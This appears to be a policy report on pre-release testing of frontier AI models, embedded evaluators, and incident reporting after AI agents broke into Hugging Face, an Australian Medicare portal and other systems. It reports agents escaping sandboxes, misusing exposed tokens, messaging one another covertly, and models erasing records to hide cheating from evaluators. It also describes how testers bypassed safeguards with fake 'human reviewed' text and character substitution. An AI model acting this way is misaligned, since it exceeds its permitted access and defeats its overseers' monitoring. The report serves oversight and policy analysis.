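UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, but it has a much larger budget and has kept publishing results. In a December 2025 report, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported progress, as its experts took about ten minutes to find a bypass for biological misuse on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. CAISI has published much less since June 2026, so outsiders have a harder time judging whether the American tests are finding similar problems.

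### What did the companies gain?

The most detailed evidence comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The flaws could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on sites where they had logged in.

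OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other defences would block an attack. CAISI got past those defences by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, a model without the usual refusals, and the reasoning of the monitor that watches for dangerous requests. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports. Seeing why the monitor let a request through saves testers time because they don't have to guess which wording got past it, but the same access would be very useful to someone trying to misuse the model.

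Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to the filters that protect its Claude models against requests about biological weapons. The testers got past early versions with hidden text falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request. They also disguised forbidden words by substituting characters. One bypass worked on so many kinds of request that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking the technique.

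These accounts are good evidence that government testers can find flaws that a well-funded company has missed. The companies chose which findings to publish, and both wanted good relations with the two governments, but the accounts are specific, and OpenAI's describes a mistake by its own engineers.

Microsoft also expects to benefit. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told CNN that CAISI could add "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to the company's own tests (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

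### What can the testers miss?

A developer can leave CAISI's programme, and the public can't easily tell what it agreed to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The full terms of the later agreements don't appear to be public either. If a company withheld its strongest model, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had broken its agreement.

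CAISI may also struggle to test everything it receives. Its budget is small, and Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the center lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. Testing a model that works for hours on each hacking task is expensive even once, and much more so if the test is repeated hundreds of times.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. People who understand frontier models have often worked for a developer, so a rule against such ties would leave CAISI with few candidates. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so developers may wonder who would hold their test results if a later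 administration closed it.

A bigger gap is that pre-release tests don't cover models that never leave the company. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing group Apollo Research, points out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before the final pre-release testing stage. A model used only by a company's own engineers can still break into another company. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the people and systems around a model, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

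CAISI has access to some unreleased models, so it has some insight into this danger. But testing a model on CAISI's own tasks wouldn't show that the developer had switched off an alarm inside its own network. Discovering that requires examining the company as well as the model.

### What does Executive Order 14409 ask for?

In an order of 2 June 2026, President Trump created a separate route for models with strong hacking abilities. He told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to lead the work with advice from other agencies, and gave them until 1 August.

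Officials had to develop the classified test of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has to consult CISA's director and others before designating a model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know the threshold may therefore have to approach the government just to learn whether its model counts.

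The order sets out three forms of voluntary cooperation. A developer can ask whether the framework covers a model it is still building. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that a company protecting power stations, for example, gets the model early.

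Trusted partners may receive a model well before the public does. If a developer planned to give partners the controller-hacking model on 1 October, the government could receive it from 1 September. Officials could warn the waterworks during that month, but the order gives them no power to extend it. If the developer never planned to give the model to anyone outside the company, there would be no release date to determine when the government's access starts.

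The test also covers only hacking. A model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but ordinary at breaking into computers would fall outside this framework, although CAISI could still test it under an agreement.

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including limits on use and disclosure. These requirements address several of the developers' main worries, but the order doesn't say what counts as appropriate. Mondaq's legal analysis *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that officials still had to work out how to protect model weights and trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies taking part may face more probing questions about their training data, their models' design and the results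 of their own safety tests.

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but this is not a complete ban, because Congress could still require a licence and officials may have powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Mondaq's analysis suggests that taking part may become almost compulsory in practice, since a developer that refuses could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

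### Did the government issue the framework?

The government doesn't appear to have published the framework. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents.

Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the testing measures or when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

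There doesn't seem to be a public list of companies that have joined, either. Neither attending the August meeting nor having an existing agreement with CAISI would show that a developer had accepted the terms. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. It has less reason to hide the confidentiality rules, because publishing them wouldn't help anyone cheat and developers would want to study them before deciding whether to join.

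### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also promised to let private evaluators examine how they work. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that called for independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord doesn't necessarily give outside auditors the same access as employees, so a company could comply with it without matching Amodei's promise.

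Anthropic has gone furthest in opening its internal systems to outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026, the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted information.

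OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
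| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months, with access to approved employees |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

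According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's evaluators may receive source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

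Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but argues that they don't meet Altman's promise.

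Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

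Employees may also be afraid to speak openly to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Whoever is right, engineers who saw colleagues fired may be less willing to describe a failed safeguard to evaluators such as Apollo.

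Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different question about independence. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

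The accord's promises were still unfinished in early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also planned to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed that audits of those controls need standards (Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026)). Without such standards, one company's auditor might inspect its network while another's might only read its policies.

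### Why is a test easier to accept than a request for documents?

A test of the controller-hacking model shows CAISI only what the model can do. If CAISI instead asked for every internal memo about the model, it might learn how the company trained it, when managers first heard of the danger and which engineers objected to a release. The developer can also close the testers' accounts when they finish, so the government holds fewer company files that hackers could steal or rivals could request.

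A company that lets a government test its model can get useful findings in return, as OpenAI did when CAISI found a working attack on its agent. An agency that receives only memos may have little feedback to offer.

One developer was reportedly advised not to help assess weapons risks, which suggests that testing carries some legal risk. But the company learns the result at the same time as the government, so it can start fixing a problem before anyone accuses it of ignoring it.

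Developers may also agree to testing because it is unlikely to expose what they want to hide. A developer usually decides which model to submit, and testers find only what they look for. A company that protects its model weights poorly could safely let an agency test the model's hacking ability, since the test wouldn't reveal the poor protection. Agencies mainly learn about a model's capabilities and about flaws in the model and its safeguards, but they learn little about the developer's internal security, attempted break-ins or past incidents.

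However, developers do show documents to some outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, including how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public details could appear in the public report. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access partly because it can't publish information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

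Developers therefore seem to care less about whether an outsider reads a document than about where the document stays and what the outsider can do with it. CAISI could copy some of METR's terms, such as letting the company request narrow redactions. It is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). But the government, unlike METR, can impose export controls or keep a software flaw secret to use it for spying, so a developer might reasonably show METR a document that it would still hesitate to show the government.

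## What have developers reported after incidents, and do legal duties change it?

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into other people's computers, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. A government can't learn from a pre-release test that such a break-in has already happened. California and the European Union already had laws on reporting AI incidents, but neither clearly applied, so the companies largely chose whom to tell and when.

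### Who found out, and when?

The table gives the known dates, all in 2026. A blank cell means that no clear date is public.

| Case | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | | | | 30 July |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | May | | | | 4 September, by Reuters |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September | Late September, by the prime minister |
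| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | | | | | By 9 September |
| Meta | | | | | By 9 September |
| OpenAI and New South Wales | Late September or early October | | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to investigate their agents. The next day they found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised the credentials from its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same break-in. In its first public notice the following day, OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

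OpenAI acted quickly once it had connected the attack to its models, but the attack was already public. Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

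It is less clear when OpenAI itself told the government. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, without giving a date, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no government agency.

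Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That same day, other agents set up a project on Hugging Face's site, using access tokens that six accounts there had exposed online. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't understand at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

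On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store made by JFrog. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the next day, probably in part because coordinated vulnerability disclosure is routine for engineers. In its account of the events in May, OpenAI mentions no similar warning to Hugging Face about the misused tokens.

Outsiders can't easily check why nobody acted sooner. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Fortune (2026) reports that the study covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated.

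OpenAI may not have disclosed the German case at all. Its agents had been leaving one another messages on a wiki, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, according to Fortune (2026). The research group Nightingale found that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. It inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew well before Reuters reported the case in September. But the visit records don't show how senior those employees were, or whether they considered telling anyone.

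Much less is public about the other companies. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the break-ins happened during misconfigured tests going back to April, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Mission Local says Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

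In late July, KQED had listed Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI among the developers that hadn't revealed any such event. It warned that this didn't mean nothing had happened, and Meta's disclosure soon afterwards supported that warning. Google's silence in July likewise doesn't show whether it had an incident.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to collect Australian public health data got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI said the files contained no personal health records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the breach minor.

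On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in and the risks of AI agents. The directorate didn't yet know that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face case. In early September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman. About a week later, on 10 September, OpenAI told the government about the breach by emailing a publicly listed address at Services Australia. It isn't public whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles. Albanese announced the breach in late September and said he was deeply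 disappointed by the delay.

Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the late notice "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

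Kwon said OpenAI had delayed partly because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations. Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical problem, so they looked for technical staff to contact instead of a minister, he said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information.

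Neither explanation involves trade secrets, investors or distrust of government, which suggests that a developer can be slow to report simply because nobody has decided who should tell whom. However, Kwon was defending his company in public, and OpenAI might also say "we wanted more facts" if lawyers had held the email back. Internal messages from August would help to settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

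### Late detection and late reporting

The Australian government heard about the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered it sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after the breach, and took another 10 to 40 days to report it. Most of the delay was therefore probably due to late detection. A reporting deadline wouldn't have fixed that, because such deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident.

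In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI noticed unusual activity about six days after the intrusion ended and told the victim the day after the alert. But the date when a company "discovered" an incident can be unclear. An internal team saw agents breaking the rules in May, but the people in charge of incident response didn't understand what was happening until July. A regulator might count a reporting deadline from May, while the company's lawyers would probably prefer July.

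OpenAI has since tried to shorten both delays. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which let it warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The faster warning is encouraging, but it is a single case and came about a week before OpenAI had to face Parliament.

Finding old incidents is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 processors. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and a company that doesn't search won't find old incidents to report.

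### What did Executive Order 14110 require?

The US government once required developers to report on their models before anything had gone wrong, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

The order applied to companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model weights, and the results of safety tests. The first reports were due within 90 days. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly and giving companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions,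 but it never finalized that rule.

The Defense Production Act barred officials from publishing information that a company had submitted in confidence unless the president found that keeping it secret would harm national defence. Anyone who wilfully refused to answer could face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had passed the law to help factories supply the military, and that using it to supervise software routinely stretched it too far.

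In January 2024 the White House said it was compelling developers to report under the order, but the reports aren't public, so it is hard to say how candid the developers were. The order covered internal security details, which companies are especially reluctant to share. It might have alerted the Commerce Department to a powerful internal model like the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, but it didn't set a deadline for telling anyone about a break-in. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

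### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if this causes death or injury
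- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under these conditions, if a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's model weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone wouldn't trigger a report, although cybersecurity agencies would badly want to know.

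A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the emergency office will send the governor and legislature a yearly report that doesn't name companies.

The largest developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law provides a confidential way to submit these summaries, according to the copy published by the firm Sidley. The summaries could reveal that a company considers an internal model dangerous, but they need not describe a particular break-in.

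At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

A lawyer could dispute that last point. The exclusion applies to deception during a test designed to elicit it, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so the evaluator wouldn't notice them cheating. But deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and an attempt to steal test answers may not show that.

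Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would mainly help companies detect such behaviour sooner. A company could follow the rule and still wait a month to tell the victim, unless the state also widened the duty to report.

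### The other reporting duties

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury in some cases; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Unclear from public summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
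| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure; the code adds serious security breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US critical-infrastructure law of 2022 | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours | CISA | Exempt from FOIA; courts can't admit the report as evidence | No fixed fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |

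New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't apply to any of the 2026 cases. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the difference matters little if most break-ins don't count as incidents in either state.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside safety auditors. An auditor could find an incident that the company had missed or decided not to report. An audit could have helped in May, when some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking the rules but the leaders of its incident response hadn't understood the danger.

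The EU's duty covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must also secure the model and the computers it runs on. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Commission can demand documents whether or not an incident has occurred.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that follow it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. They can send a short first report and add details later, which fits what Kwon says OpenAI learned in Australia. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter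 on safety and security.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act instead requires the company under attack to report. Congress passed it in 2022, but the duty starts only when a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and then aimed for May 2026. Press accounts of the Hugging Face attack don't mention the rule, which is weak evidence that it still wasn't in force in July.

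### Would these duties have covered the 2026 cases?

California's law, SB 53, didn't cover the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic or Meta, or the one on the German wiki, according to Mission Local. The Medicare breach wouldn't have qualified either, since it injured nobody and exposed only general statistics. State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When companies send no reports, outsiders can't tell whether they had nothing to report or ignored the law.

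Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. Wiener has an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, but the bill would have required a report of increased risk even if no one had been hurt.

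The EU's duty might have covered part of the Hugging Face case. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duty applies once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI had put that model on the European market by July, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had to report the model's actions, even though the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The Medicare breach involved an unreleased model, so the duty probably would not have covered it.

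The US infrastructure law puts the duty to report on the victim, so Hugging Face would have had to report if the rule had been in force and covered a company of its type and size. This arrangement works when victims know they have been affected. Services Australia apparently didn't know, and the US law wouldn't have applied to it anyway.

Even a law that covered the Medicare breach might not have produced a warning much sooner. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 31 August, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 15 September, five days after it sent its email. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 3 September.

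None of the AI laws in the table generally requires a developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into. If OpenAI had reported the incident to California or EU authorities, the report would have reached Services Australia only if an official passed it on.

### Australia's planned duty

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had ordered after the Medicare breach. One was for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of break-ins by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check its account of what went wrong.

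Australia's acceptance of the review's recommendations didn't create a duty to report or set a starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). But the government has said it will legislate, and Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* lists rapid reporting, independent model testing, and security controls among the planned requirements for frontier developers. A new regulator would be able to impose penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

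Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. This could make developers more careful, but also slower to admit that an agent had got into a government computer. The government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, but it hasn't decided how long they will have to report.

*Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a duty for AI companies to report hacks. If the duty includes hacks by a developer's own unreleased models, it would apply to the Medicare breach, which the American and European laws probably would not have covered.

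### Do mandates secure a minimum or discourage anything more?

OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon told the Australian committee that a legal requirement would set "clear expectations", whereas the company had been trying to invent its own standard for voluntary action. With a legal deadline, its staff would not have had to decide how many facts they needed before writing to Services Australia.

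A reporting duty on every developer would also make openness less damaging to a company, because none would stand out as the only one to report break-ins by its agents. The duty would cover developers that have stayed out of voluntary arrangements, too.

California chose a law of this kind partly to learn what the risks are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the state as trusting companies to manage risks while giving officials the means to check their claims. On this view, California can improve its rules as evidence arrives, but must still ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The 2026 cases support that warning, since officials learned about them mainly from the victims, the press and the companies' announcements.

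Opponents of mandates argue that they discourage informal conversations with agencies, because those conversations can become legal evidence. Suppose an engineer notices an agent behaving oddly and wants to call CISA that afternoon. If her company must report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, a regulator could later use her call as evidence of when the company discovered it. The company's lawyers might then tell engineers not to contact any agency until the lawyers have decided whether the event is an incident. CISA would get a more accurate report, but later, and might hear nothing about events that fell just short of the reporting threshold.

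Companies can also treat the reporting threshold as the limit of what they should share. After California said the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify, OpenAI could truthfully say it had broken no reporting rule. It still published a 37-page account and let outsiders write a 91-page one, so SB 53 evidently didn't stop it from sharing more than the law required. But this is weak evidence that mandates don't discourage voluntary sharing, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI needed to explain itself.

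A duty to report incidents once they are discovered may discourage companies from looking for them. OpenAI searched its old records and voluntarily sent more than 100 warnings. If each warning had exposed the company to a fine for the break-in itself, it would have had a financial reason to search less thoroughly. A fine for late reporting wouldn't have this effect if the deadline ran from the day OpenAI found the incident.

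Experience in older industries suggests that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. Many defence contractors have a 72-hour reporting duty and also use the NSA's voluntary services. Since 2022 US banks have had to tell their regulators about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and they still exchange warnings through FS-ISAC. It is hard to say whether the mandates reduced voluntary sharing, because it is unknown how much these firms would have shared otherwise.

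There is some evidence that mandatory disclosure can help the public. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they passed laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. They estimated that these laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. The benefit was modest, and the study didn't measure whether companies became less open with cybersecurity agencies.

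The case for a mandate is strongest when an agent has broken into someone else's system. OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack. Services Australia was not notified until at least ten days after OpenAI's discovery, and the German wiki may never have been notified. A mandate could have discouraged little voluntary sharing, because developers were volunteering so little early information about such break-ins.

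The case for a legal duty to report is weaker for near-misses, which the Frontier Model Forum would mostly leave to voluntary exchange. But voluntary exchange only works if developers actually share what they find. In May, OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and the public didn't learn of it until August. No developer or agency has said that the information was shared privately before then.

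## Which designs could answer which reasons for reluctance?

No single arrangement addresses every reason a developer may have for withholding information. A promise not to use a report in court won't stop a hacker from stealing it, and letting officials read a document only at the company's offices won't help a hospital that urgently needs a warning. Governments and older industries have tried several designs, each meant to address one or two of the reasons for reluctance.

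### Australia's limited-use rule

Suppose a hacker breaks into a developer's network, and the developer wants help from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) but suspects it broke privacy law by storing customers' data carelessly. Under Australia's limited-use rule, the developer can send its records to ASD, and ASD can't give them to the privacy regulator to build a case against the developer.

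The rule comes from Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* and took effect on 30 November 2024. It covers information that an affected organisation volunteers, or lets ASD collect, about an actual or possible cyber incident. ASD may use the information to help the victim, warn others and brief ministers. ASD may also share it with intelligence agencies and enforcement bodies, but none of them may use it to pursue the company for breaking a civil or regulatory law.

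The government's copy is also inadmissible against the company in most criminal, civil and tribunal proceedings. Sharing the information doesn't waive legal privilege, and courts can't make ASD's staff testify about it. These protections go further than the American 2015 Act, which doesn't stop a report from being used in a lawsuit over the incident itself.

The rule protects a company's report, with several exceptions, but doesn't excuse the company's conduct. Police may use the information to investigate a crime by the company, though they generally can't use it as evidence in court. Royal commissions and coroners can also consider it. The Australian Signals Directorate tells companies that regulators can use their own powers to demand the same facts from them.

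ASD says in its annual report that it doesn't share what a company provides "without your express consent" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). But the Act allows sharing without consent for many purposes, so a later director could change this policy without asking Parliament.

The rule fits an attack on a developer's own network well, but other AI information less well. The Act counts the discovery of a software vulnerability as an incident, which could include the flaw in the industrial controller. However, the flaw must actually or potentially affect the organisation supplying the information. The manufacturer and the waterworks would qualify, but a developer whose model only found the flaw might not. A safeguard bypass that produces advice on biological weapons would probably fall outside the rule, because it doesn't threaten a computer.

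Who receives the information also matters. The rule covers only reports to ASD or, under a separate law, to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, but OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

Australia's planned duty to report AI incidents could create another gap in protection. The limited-use rule excludes information that companies must provide under certain listed laws, and the government can add laws to the list. If it adds the law that creates the new duty, a developer could have less protection for a compulsory report than for a voluntary one.

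### Has the rule increased reporting?

In the year to June 2026, the first full financial year under the rule, ASD responded to 1,524 incidents, up from 1,253 the year before (Xinhua, *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year*, 2026). Martin reports that ASD thought the increase "likely" reflected better awareness and reporting culture, but still believed most cybercrime went unreported.

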